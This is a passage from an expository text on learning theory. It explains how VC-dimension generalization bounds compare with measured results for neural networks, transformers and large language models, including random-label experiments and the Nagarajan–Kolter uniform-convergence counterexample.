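The largest single reduction in the number of examples comes from the constants. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) uses for comparison a later version of the bound by Vapnik, in which the exponent is about −ε²n instead of −ε²n/8. The 1971 proof required a rule's error rate on the second sample to be within ε/2 of its true error. This guaranteed a gap of only ε/2 between the two samples' error rates, which made the exponent 4 times smaller. But the second sample's error rate only needs to fall on the opposite side of the true error from the training error, which happens with a probability of at least about 1/4. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the shuffle. The training sample is half of the 2n papayas, so its error rate varies less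 around their average than it would if we drew from an endless supply.

The union bound over labelings accounts for most of what is left, and thresholds show how much it can waste. On an island where no papaya is tasty, the rule "tasty if at least this soft" mislabels exactly the papayas that are at least that soft. The largest gap in the class is then the largest difference between the observed and the true distribution of softness. Kolmogorov and Smirnov worked out how this difference behaves in the 1930s. For large n and continuous measurements, the probability that it exceeds ε is

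2·exp(−2nε²) − 2·exp(−8nε²) + 2·exp(−18nε²) − …

The first term is Hoeffding's bound for a single rule, and the others are negligible here. So 738 papayas are enough for all the thresholds at once, while the 1971 theorem requires about 50,900. The union bound adds a separate failure probability for each of the 2n + 1 labelings, even though neighboring thresholds nearly always fail on the same samples.

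The theorem also has to cover the worst distribution and the worst rule, one that is wrong half the time. The normal approximation gave 385 examples for such a rule, but it gives only 73 for a rule with a true error of 5%. Bottou (2014), in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, adds that the count includes many patterns of mistakes that no reasonable learning method would produce.

### Bounds against measured learning curves

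Around 1990, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro compared the performance of small neural networks with the bounds. They began with networks that had 50 inputs and no hidden units. These networks represent half-spaces, a class with a VC dimension of 51. In one task, each input was 0 or 1, and the label depended on whether more than half of the inputs were 1. In the other, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depended on whether their sum exceeded 25.

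They trained 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, training each one to classify all its examples correctly. They discarded the few runs that failed and measured the error of the others on 2,048 new examples. In this realizable case, the VC bound on error falls roughly like d/n.

With real-valued inputs, the average error fell like 1/n. That curve fitted the data with a squared correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.943 for an exponential. With binary inputs, an exponential fitted better, with a squared correlation of 0.982. Both tasks used the same class of rules, so the VC dimension can't explain the difference, which must come from the inputs and the target rule.

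Cohn and Tesauro found the same contrast in a harder pair of tasks, where a 26th input could reverse the correct label. They used networks with three hidden units and sample sizes of up to 1,000. The error on the real-valued task again fell as 1/n. The error on the binary task seemed to fall exponentially, though a check against artificial data with similar noise was inconclusive.

All the measured curves lay below the theoretical ones, but the real-valued curves came within a small constant factor of one of them. This gives only limited support to the 1971 theorem, because that theoretical curve bounds the expected error of an ideal (Bayes-optimal) method when some rule is perfect, which is far easier to bound than the largest gap in a class. Cohn and Tesauro acknowledge that this bound may not strictly apply to their networks.

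Some statistical theories of the time explained exponential learning by a gap in the range of possible errors, meaning that few or no imperfect rules come close to perfect. The journal version, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992), reports no evidence of such a gap, so the faster learning remained unexplained.

### Measuring the dimension by experiment

For many classes, nobody can calculate the VC dimension. *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (Vapnik, Levin and LeCun, 1994) proposed estimating it from the largest difference between a rule's error rates on two samples of n examples. The second-sample step of the proof bounds this same difference.

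Their method finds this difference by ordinary training. The newcomer takes 2n labelled papayas, divides them into halves and reverses every label in the second half. Suppose a rule's error rates by the correct labels are ν₁ on the first half and ν₂ on the second. On the altered data, it makes mistakes on a share ν₁ of the first half and 1 − ν₂ of the second. Minimizing the total therefore maximizes ν₂ − ν₁. The newcomer repeats this on many samples, averages the differences, does the same for several values of n, and looks for the d that best fits the results to a theoretical curve. With τ = n/d and L = ln(2τ) + 1, the curve is

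Φ(τ) = 0.16·L/(τ − 0.149)·(1 + √(1 + 1.2·(τ − 0.149)/L)).

For τ below 1/2, the curve is 1 because a class of dimension d can shatter some set of 2n examples when 2n is at most d. It can then get one half entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Vapnik and colleagues chose the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically. According to *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011), the method recovered the known dimension of linear classifiers, which is p + 1 for p measurements.

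The fitted curve also gives a rough idea of how loose the theorem is. On the curve, the expected largest difference between the halves is 5.5 percentage points at 100 examples per unit of dimension. At the same sample size, the 1971 theorem allows a gap of 71 points for a class of large dimension. The first figure is an average difference between samples and the second is a limit on the distance from the true error, but this can't explain why the second is 13 times the first.

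A bound computed from an estimated dimension isn't guaranteed to hold, because the estimate may be too low. If training fails to find the rule with the fewest mistakes on the altered data, the measured difference is too small, and so is the estimate. Random variation between samples adds to the uncertainty, and *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* later refined the method to address this. McDonald and colleagues tried to restore the guarantee by proving that the estimate is close to the true dimension with high probability. They then added a safety margin to the estimate and added the chance of a bad estimate to the bound's failure probability.

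In his doctoral thesis in statistics, *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, Mpoudeu (2017) disputes this proof. He finds a gap in its chain of inequalities, questions the derivation of the curve, and reports that the original procedure was unstable in his simulations. He still expects some version of the result to be true. Until someone proves one, the measured dimension is better suited to comparing models than to guaranteeing their error rates.

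### Counting the splits exactly

Leboeuf and colleagues keep the structure of the 1971 proof but replace its approximations with exact counts where they can. Suppose a rule makes no mistakes on a training sample of ten papayas, and we want to know how many it could make on a second sample of ten. If it mislabels three of the 20 papayas, all three land in the second sample in 10.5% of the ways to split the 20 into two samples of ten. For four mistakes, the figure is 4.3%. At a tolerance of 5%, we can therefore rule out four or more mistakes, but not three.

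The same calculation works for any number k of training mistakes. We find the smallest total number of mistakes that would leave k or fewer in the training sample with a probability below the tolerance. This is called inverting the tail of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. To cover the whole class, Leboeuf and colleagues divide the tolerance δ by four times the growth function. The factor of 4 comes from the second-sample step, where a probability of 1/4 replaces the 1/2 of the original proof.

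They also drop the convention that both samples have the same size. Making the second sample larger requires no extra data, because that sample is imaginary. A larger second sample has an error rate closer to the true error. It also increases the number of labelings, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. When the training error is below about 10%, the best second sample is usually about four times as large as the training sample. Across 880 combinations of settings, choosing the best size improved the bound by 8% to 10% on average.

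The table gives their limits on the true error when a rule from a class of dimension 50 makes no errors on 2,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|
| Vapnik's relative bound | 54.7% |
| Vapnik's later version of the general bound | 37.0% |
| Olivier Catoni's bound (2004) | 30.0% |
| Leboeuf and colleagues | 16.5% |

The original 1971 inequality gives 105% here, as we'd expect with only 40 examples per unit of dimension. The new bound drops below 100% at about 54 examples, four more than the dimension, and reaches 50% at about 400. If the rule has a training error of 10%, these figures rise to 66 and 565.

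For half-planes, a perfect training record reduces the number of examples needed. Under a simplified form of their bound, if the chosen half-plane makes no training mistakes, about 1,020 examples are enough to limit its true error to 5%, and about 675 are enough if the second sample is four times as large. The general theorem requires 127,800 for the same class.

Chaining removes the superfluous logarithm from the sample size, but the constant factor in a standard chaining bound is too large for this to help in practice. Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that such a bound becomes tighter than Vapnik's later bound only when there are about 10³³⁵ examples per unit of dimension.

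### Counting only what the method produces

Bottou instead asked how many patterns of mistakes a particular learning method produces on particular data. He used 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. He randomly split them into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and trained LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 60,000 adjustable parameters. Over 1,000 such splits, the median training error was 7.5% and the median test error was 14%.

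If the network can produce every pattern of mistakes on the 1,000 images, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and the bound on the median test error is 125%. Bottou's version of the bound counts only the patterns that training produces on some split. There would have to be 62 of these for the bound to match the measured error. He trained the network on 18,000 splits and got 18,000 different patterns. The lack of repeats implies, with 80% confidence, that training can produce more than 100 million patterns. A count of 100 million would still put the bound on the difference between the two error rates within a factor of two of the true difference, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the count.

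The patterns were also far from independent. Two of them typically differed on about 75 of the 1,000 images, compared with about 180 if each pattern were shuffled at random. Only a minority of images switched between right and wrong when the network was trained on a different split. The union bound is therefore very inaccurate here too. Grouping similar patterns gave bounds within a factor of two of the measured test error.

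This is a large improvement on 125%, but it required thousands of training runs and the labels of the test images. Bottou concedes that measuring the test error directly takes a fraction of the effort. He defends the exercise as a way to understand the mathematics, and it works for that purpose because it identifies the union bound as the main remaining source of error.

### A limit on improvement

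A better proof could not bring the 127,800 below about 610, because the bound has to hold for every island and some islands need that many papayas. Suppose an island has three equally common kinds of papaya, which don't lie on a line in the chart, and a fair coin decides each papaya's taste. Every half-plane then has a true error of 1/2. Half-planes shatter the three kinds, so ERM can give each kind the label that is more common for it in the sample. On average, this puts its training error about 0.4·√(3/n) below 1/2. Keeping the gap between training and true error within five points in 95% of samples takes about 610 papayas.

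No guarantee that covers all distributions and depends only on n, d and δ can require fewer examples than that. For half-planes, a better proof could reduce the 1971 figure by a factor of at most about 210. The same argument works for any class of dimension d, with d kinds of papaya in place of three. When d is large, guaranteeing a gap of five points takes at least about 64 examples per unit of dimension, while the theorem requires 39,000. Better constants can narrow this range, but they can't make the guarantee informative when there are fewer than d examples.

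ERM's training error on this island is close to one half, so a bound that uses the training error can be tighter when that error is low. But Devroye and Lugosi (1995) show that even when some rule in the class is perfect, the lower bound for any learning method has nearly the same form as the upper bound, apart from constants. Any further improvement has to use properties of the distribution or the learning method.

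### What a held-out test certifies

The newcomer can avoid most of this by setting some papayas aside, training on the rest by any method, and counting the finished rule's mistakes on the held-out ones. The rule was fixed before this test, so the figure of 738 applies whatever the VC dimension of the class. If the rule makes no mistakes, 59 held-out papayas are enough for 95% confidence that its true error is at most 5%, because a rule with a higher error would get all 59 right with a probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. John Langford's test bound extends this exact calculation to any number of mistakes.

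Bottou concludes that holding out data is almost always the most accurate way to estimate the true error, and that the better estimate easily makes up for the smaller training set. If there are too few examples to hold any out, he recommends cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and holds out each in turn.

The test certifies the error rate of one rule on papayas from the same source as the held-out ones. It doesn't show why the rule works or how well the same method would do with other data. If the newcomer retrains on all the papayas after the test, they get a new rule that hasn't been tested.

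Testing several rules on the same papayas weakens the guarantee. If the newcomer fixes 100 rules before looking at any test result, the union bound raises the required number of papayas from 738 to 1,659. Many more are needed if each result influences the next rule. Suppose the newcomer learns only whether each new rule beats the best one so far. A hundred such answers can lead to about 2¹⁰⁰ different rules, and applying the union bound to all of them requires about 14,600 papayas.

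This isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each papaya is tasty, and the newcomer has 738 test papayas and 101 rules that guess at random. They test each rule, reverse any that scores below one half, and combine all 101 in a majority vote. The rules now agree with the test labels about 1.5 percentage points more often than chance, on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The vote has an error of about 38% on the test papayas, but its true error is still 50%. The newcomer has in effect trained on the test set, using only the scores. Researchers who share a public benchmark need fresh test data to find out whether they have done the same.

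## What do the bounds say about neural networks and language models?

A half-plane has three adjustable numbers, while a neural network can have millions or billions. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The first layer receives the network's input, such as the pixels of an image, and later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. With two labels, the sign of the final sum determines which one the network predicts. The network has W parameters, which are its weights and biases, and L layers. A fixed arrangement of units defines a class of rules, with one rule for each setting of the parameters.

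Two activation functions matter here. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the sum itself if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

### The VC dimension of a network

The largest VC dimension that a network of threshold units with W parameters can have is of order W log W, regardless of the number of layers. For ReLU networks, the bound also depends on the number of layers, L. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the dimension is at most of order WL log W, and that some networks reach order WL log(W/L).

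The upper bound extends the method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis used for half-planes, in which each rule is a point on a chart and each input cuts the chart in two. For a network, the chart has W dimensions, one for each parameter. Each first-layer ReLU is on or off for a given input depending on the sign of its sum, which is a polynomial in the parameters. For m fixed inputs, these signs divide the chart into regions. Within a region, each first-layer output is a fixed polynomial, so the second layer's sums are also polynomials, and their signs divide the region further. This repeats for each layer up to the output, whose sign is the label.

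A lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren limits the number of pieces. If m is at least W, then m polynomials of degree at most D in W variables have at most 2(2emD/W)^W combinations of signs. Each layer multiplies the number of labelings by at most a factor of this kind, and the exponents add up to at most LW. Shattering the m inputs requires 2ᵐ labelings, so m can be at most of order WL log W. A threshold unit's output is constant within each piece, so the next layer's sums depend only on that layer's own weights. The exponents then add up to W, and the bound no longer depends on depth.

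The lower bound uses the same trick as the sine rules, which stored labels in the digits of a single number. Bartlett and colleagues build a network that stores many long binary numbers as weights. The input specifies one of the numbers and one of its digits. The first layer selects the number, and later layers read its digits in blocks and output the requested one. By their formula, a network with a million parameters and 53 layers can store 950,858 numbers of 80 digits each, and so shatter about 76 million inputs. Practical networks aren't built this way, and their parameters usually have 32 bits or fewer. A network with W 32-bit parameters has at most 2^(32W) settings, so its VC dimension is at most 32W.

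### An image network with a million parameters

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on it. The simplest has 2,352 inputs (28 by 28 pixels in three colors), one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs, and about 1.2 million parameters.

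If this network only has to separate animals from vehicles, its VC dimension is at least 399,840, because it can fit any labeling of that many points in the space of images, provided no flat surface of dimension 2,351 contains more than 2,352 of them. Randomly placed points meet this condition. For any labeling, the points labeled "animal" can be divided into at most 170 groups of up to 2,352. Some flat surface of dimension 2,351 passes through each group and misses all the other points. Three ReLUs can produce a function that is 1 on this surface and drops to 0 a short distance away on either side. The groups therefore use at most 510 of the 512 units, and the network answers "animal" if the sum of these functions is above 1/2.

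With n = 50,000, the VC dimension d is therefore well above 2n, so Π(2n) takes its largest possible value, 2²ⁿ. The 1971 bound becomes

4·2²ⁿ·exp(−ε²n/8).

Even at ε = 1, this is about 4·3.53ⁿ, or 10²⁷³⁸⁹ for 50,000 images. The theorem limits the gap between training and true error to 333 percentage points. This figure is essentially the same for every n up to d/2, so a few thousand more images would barely change it.

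A better proof wouldn't help, because the network can shatter eight times as many inputs as there are training images. By the no-free-lunch argument, every learning method then has an expected error of at least 44% on some distribution that the network could classify perfectly with the right parameters. Keeping the gap between training error and true error within five percentage points for every distribution would take at least 26 million images, and the 1971 theorem guarantees this only with about 16 billion. The bound for finite classes, which counts the possible settings of the network's 32-bit parameters, is even less useful because it limits the gap only to about 1,640 percentage points.

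### Transformers

Language models such as those behind chatbots predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which alternate ordinary layers with attention layers. For each position in the text, an attention layer scores other positions and averages their contents, weighted by the scores.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, find that reading a long text adds little to the VC dimension. For texts of T tokens, the dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and some transformers reach order LW log(TW/L). The result is for hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. The proof again counts regions of the chart. Comparing the scores of every pair of positions adds many more polynomials, but the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number.

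Real models use softmax attention, which weights each position by an exponential of its score, and the counting lemma for polynomials doesn't cover exponentials. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, use a more general theorem to show that the VC dimension of a transformer of fixed size grows at most like T⁴, where T is the number of positions. Each attention layer has about T² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the logarithm of the number of regions can grow with the square of the number of exponentials. Dooley, Yang and colleagues also construct a transformer whose VC dimension grows at least in proportion to T if its encoding of positions can vary. The true growth rate lies between these two bounds.

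### A model with 379 billion parameters

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released with their training data. The largest has 379 billion parameters and 61 layers. Its main training phase used 15.1 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192.

This gives about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the image network had 24 parameters per image. If tokens count as examples, the model is much closer to the conditions VC theory requires. Nobody has calculated its VC dimension, and the bounds for transformers leave out the constants. The table assumes that d equals W, which is low compared with LW log(TW). The last column instead uses the bound for finite classes. The released weights take up 758 gigabytes, at 16 bits per parameter, so the model has at most 2 to the power of 6.07 trillion possible settings.

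| Unit that counts as one example | Number of examples | Limit on the gap, 1971 theorem with d = W | Limit on the gap, counting 16-bit settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 15.1 trillion | 104 points | 37 points |
| Sequence of 8,192 tokens | 1.84 billion | 333 points | about 3,400 points |

The 1971 bound is vacuous in both rows. It is weaker still for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Setting d = W and counting each token as an example gives a limit of 135 points.

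The 37-point bound in the last column would be informative. If a model predicted the wrong token 40% of the time in training, its true error would be at most 77%. Random guessing among the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary is wrong 99.9996% of the time. But the bound holds only if the 15.1 trillion tokens are independent draws from one distribution.

### How language modelling departs from the theory

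Tokens in a document are not independent. A document that has mentioned papayas once is likely to mention them again, and a copied paragraph determines hundreds of tokens at once. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole sequence as one example. When they study models that learn from worked solutions, they also count all the tokens of a solution as one example, however long the solution is.

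Even sequences may not be independent, because a long document can fill several of them. The pipelines for K2-Horizon also produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Some of it was rewritten from existing material, and two rewrites of the same page are not independent. The effective number of examples is unknown, and the table shows how much the bounds depend on it. Guarantees that allow for dependence between tokens need a different argument.

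The text also doesn't come from one fixed distribution. The largest K2-Horizon model trained in two phases, the second with a different mix of data. It then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, code and reasoning, and after that on tasks such as search and tool use. The text its users give it comes from yet another distribution.

VC theory also assumes two labels, but this is the easiest mismatch to repair. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points to the Natarajan dimension, which generalizes the VC dimension to classes with many labels. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which we can pick two different labels per input so that the class can produce every combination of the picked labels. In the standard bounds, the number of labels multiplies the required sample size by at most the natural logarithm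 of that number, which is 12.4 for a vocabulary of 250,624.

A more serious problem is that the loss used to train language models has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training minimizes the average log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives probability zero to a token that appears once in a trillion tokens, its true average loss is infinite, but its loss on a training set without that token can be low.

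Mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions restores a limit on the loss. If random guessing makes up 1% of the mix, the loss never exceeds about 17. But the gap the bound allows grows with the range of the loss, so the 37 points would become a gap of about 6.4, even if the tokens were independent. For comparison, guessing every token at random gives a loss of only 12.4.

### Networks trained on random labels

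Image classification is a cleaner test of what VC theory can explain, because these mismatches are absent or much milder there. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, then trained networks in the same way as with the true labels. Nothing a network could learn from the random labels would help it classify new images.

The networks in the table fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Two have only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The others, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, so they apply the same small sets of weights at every place in the image. Batch normalization rescales the sums within a layer during training.

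| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Test error, true labels and weight decay | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 14.0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 18.0% | 17.0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 22.6% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
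| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 46.7% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Every network had 0% training error on the true labels, except the last one with weight decay, which had 0.2%. Fitting random labels with the same training settings took only a small constant factor longer.

Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of each image in a different random order and, in another experiment, replaced the images with random noise. The networks still reached zero training error, and they began to fit sooner than with real images and random labels, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of similar things do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the full training set, but their test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels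 grew.

Regularization, any technique meant to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in the sample, made less difference than the theory of the time suggested. In the table, weight decay changed the test error by about one percentage point or less. Training on randomly cropped copies of the images helped more, reducing Inception's test error from 14.3% to 10.7%. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks could still fit random labels, but AlexNet couldn't.

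The results were similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network without regularization had a training error of 0.5% and a test error of 40.2% on the true labels. Adding weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and altered copies of the images reduced the test error to 22.2%. On random labels, the training error was 4.8% without regularization and 8.8% with weight decay and dropout. The test error was 99.9% in both cases, the same as guessing.

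Models other than neural networks can also fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training digits exactly with a kernel method, a relative of the support vector machine, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding regularization didn't improve it.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels learn properties of the images as well as the labels. Training first on random labels sometimes helped a network learn from new images later, and sometimes hindered that learning.

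### Memorization and the theorem

Training may reach only a small part of the class, in which case, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, a network's effective capacity may be lower than its nominal capacity. The random labels limit how small that part can be. If we divide the ten CIFAR-10 labels into two groups of five, a random labeling with ten labels becomes a random labeling with two. If training could produce fewer than 5% of all two-label labelings of the 50,000 images, the chance that it could fit a random one would be below 5%. Inception did fit one, so we can be 95% confident that training can produce at least 5% of them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the rules that training can reach then shatter at least 24,800 of the images. The 1971 theorem still allows a gap of at least 235 percentage points when applied to these rules alone.

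The experiment is consistent with the theorem, which neither guarantees nor rules out a small gap when the sample is small compared with the VC dimension. Inception's gap was 14 points on the true labels and 90 on the random ones. Zhao describes uniform convergence bounds for models that fit their data perfectly as potentially "valid but numerically loose". Sterkenburg and colleagues also accept the classical theorems but conclude that the theorems can't explain why these networks predict well.

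Improving the constants can't fix this, because the two runs used the same network, images, sample size and training method, and differed only in the labels. A guarantee that depends only on what they shared has to hold for the random labels too, so it must allow a gap of about 90 points. This rules out informative bounds based only on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity (how well a class can fit random labels on the given inputs) or uniform stability (a limit on how much replacing one example can change a method's predictions, whatever the labels are). To explain the 14-point gap, a bound has to use something that changes with the labels, such as the particular rule that training finds.

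## Could a sharper uniform convergence bound explain deep learning?

The 1971 theorem covers every rule that a network can represent. A natural fix is to apply uniform convergence only to the rules that training reaches, and to describe them by a property that can change with the labels, such as the size of the network's weights. A theorem that covers all networks with small weights at once would apply to a network trained on the true labels if that training produces small weights, but it may not apply to one trained on random labels.

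### Rademacher complexity and norms

Bounds of this kind usually measure a class by its Rademacher complexity. For each training example, toss a fair coin and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Let ℓᵢ(h) be 1 if the rule h mislabels the i-th example and 0 if it doesn't. The Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is

Rad = E[ max over h of (σ₁ℓ₁(h) + … + σₙℓₙ(h))/n ],

where E is the expected value over the coin tosses. For a class with one rule it is 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that shatters the sample contains a rule that errs exactly where the coins show heads, so its Rademacher complexity is 1/2.

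Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than

2·Rad + 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Like the 1971 proof, the proof uses a second sample. For each i, a coin flip determines whether the i-th examples of the two samples are swapped. If the class shatters the training sample, the first term is already 1, so the bound is vacuous.

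Small weights help only in combination with a margin. Suppose a linear rule gives each papaya a score w·x, the inner product of its weights and the measurements, and calls the papaya tasty if the score is positive. Halving all the weights changes no labels, so a limit on their size doesn't reduce the number of labelings. It does limit how many papayas can have a score far from zero. As in the margin bounds for support vector machines, a training papaya therefore counts as correct only if its score has the right sign and a size of at least γ. If w has length at most Λ and every input has length at most R, the first term of the bound becomes

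2ΛR/(γ√n).

To derive this, we replace ℓᵢ(h) with the score w·xᵢ. The best w then points in the direction of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. Because the signs are random, this sum has a typical length of at most R√n rather than Rn, so the complexity of the scores is at most ΛR/√n. Dividing by γ converts scores into errors.

For deep networks, the corresponding bounds multiply the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, so the product limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. The bounds also include the distance between the final weights and the random initial weights. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published a bound of this form in 2017, and Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues another in 2018.

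### Bounds that grow with the training set

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter asked how such bounds change as the training set grows, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained networks with 1,024 units per layer on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits, updating the weights after each image. They stopped when the network scored the correct digit at least 10 points above every other digit on 99% of the training images.

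The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. As a result, both bounds grew like n^0.68. Over the full range of sample sizes, the bounds rose by a factor of about 43 while the test error fell by a factor of about 11. A plain VC bound is also vacuous here, but it shrinks as data accumulate.

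The growth depends on the training settings. In the table, the batch size is the number of images used for each weight update.

| Network and batch size | Norm-based bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 units per layer, batch size 1 | grow like n^0.68 | falls like n^(−0.43) |
| 1,024 units per layer, batch size 32 | fall like n^(−0.23) | falls like n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | fall like n^(−0.07) | falls like n^(−0.35) |

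With 16,384 images, reducing the batch size lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks from the same starting weights on two separate samples. The distance between the two sets of final weights also grew with n, so measuring distance from a better center than the starting weights wouldn't remove the problem. Every network on the straight line between the two had the same test error. So the region of weights that training reaches widens as n grows, but the networks in it don't get worse.

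Other norms have similar problems. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from a network's input to its output. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, computed it for ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on pictures of clothing. With one common training method, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell as the training set grew. With another, Adam, it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall, and cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it above 10⁵. These changes barely affected the test error. The same cut in the learning rate also reversed the effect of wrong training labels on the path norm.

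Larger comparisons have had mixed results. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks and found that some were promising while others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked at the worst case instead of the average. Each of its 24 measures had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Norms and margins often track test error better than the number of parameters does, as Zhao notes, but changing the learning rate can reverse the correlation, so it doesn't explain much.

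### A sample that the learned rule gets wrong

These experiments did not rule out a better measure than the norms, so Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a learning problem in which every measure of this kind fails. The version below adds specific numbers.

The newcomer buys 1,000 papayas and takes 1,000,001 measurements of each. Half of all papayas are tasty (y = +1) and half are not (y = −1). The first measurement reveals the taste, since it is always 2y/√1000, or about ±0.063. The other million are independent noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 32/1,000,000. The learning method starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each papaya, which gives the weights

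w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ.

The table breaks down a papaya's score into its parts, with a positive sign for anything that pushes toward the correct label.

| Papaya | From the informative measurement | From its own noise | From the noise of the other papayas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New papaya | 4 | 0 | about ±1 | about 4 |
| Training papaya | 4 | 32 | about ±1 | about 36 |
| Training papaya with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about ±1 | about −28 |

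The noise in a new papaya is almost perpendicular to the noise stored in the weights, so the informative measurement determines the label. The rule mislabels a new papaya only if random noise outweighs a score of 4, which happens about 0.004% of the time. It makes no mistakes on the training papayas.

If we reverse the sign of every noise measurement in the training sample, leaving the informative measurement and the taste unchanged, the noise stored in the weights pushes the rule toward the wrong label, and it gets all 1,000 papayas wrong. Normal noise is symmetric about zero, so a newcomer at the market is exactly as likely to draw the reversed sample as the original.

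Even the tightest possible uniform convergence bound fails for this reason. With δ = 0.05, we may discard any set of samples with a total probability of at most 5%. We then keep only the rules that the method learns from the remaining samples, and the bound is the largest gap that any of these rules has on any of those samples. Any smaller class would omit some rule that the method learns from them.

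We must discard the same 5% of samples for every rule, so we can't discard each rule's reversed sample separately. Whichever 5% we choose, at most another 5% of samples have reversed versions among those discarded, so at least 90% remain along with their reversed versions. For practically all of these, the rule learned from the sample has a true error of about 0.004% but an error of 100% on the reversed sample. The tightest bound on the gap between the two errors is therefore at least 99.996 percentage points.

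Nagarajan and Kolter prove this in general for δ up to 1/4. With enough noise measurements relative to n, the true error can be arbitrarily close to 0 while the bound is arbitrarily close to 1. Using a separate bound for each rule doesn't help, because nearly every learned rule has its own bad sample among the samples that remain. The norm-based bound doesn't help either. Here w has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 36, so 2ΛR/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for every n.

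They found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 for one label and a sphere of radius 1.1 for the other. The network was trained on n examples, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell roughly like 1/√n. To make the bad sample, they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new sample again has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. The network's decision boundary stayed between the spheres except near the training points, where it bulged far enough to put each moved point on the wrong side.

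Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but complicated in tiny regions around the training data. New examples almost never fall in those regions, so the complications hardly affect accuracy on new data, but a uniform convergence bound still has to account for them.

### What the 2019 theorem covers

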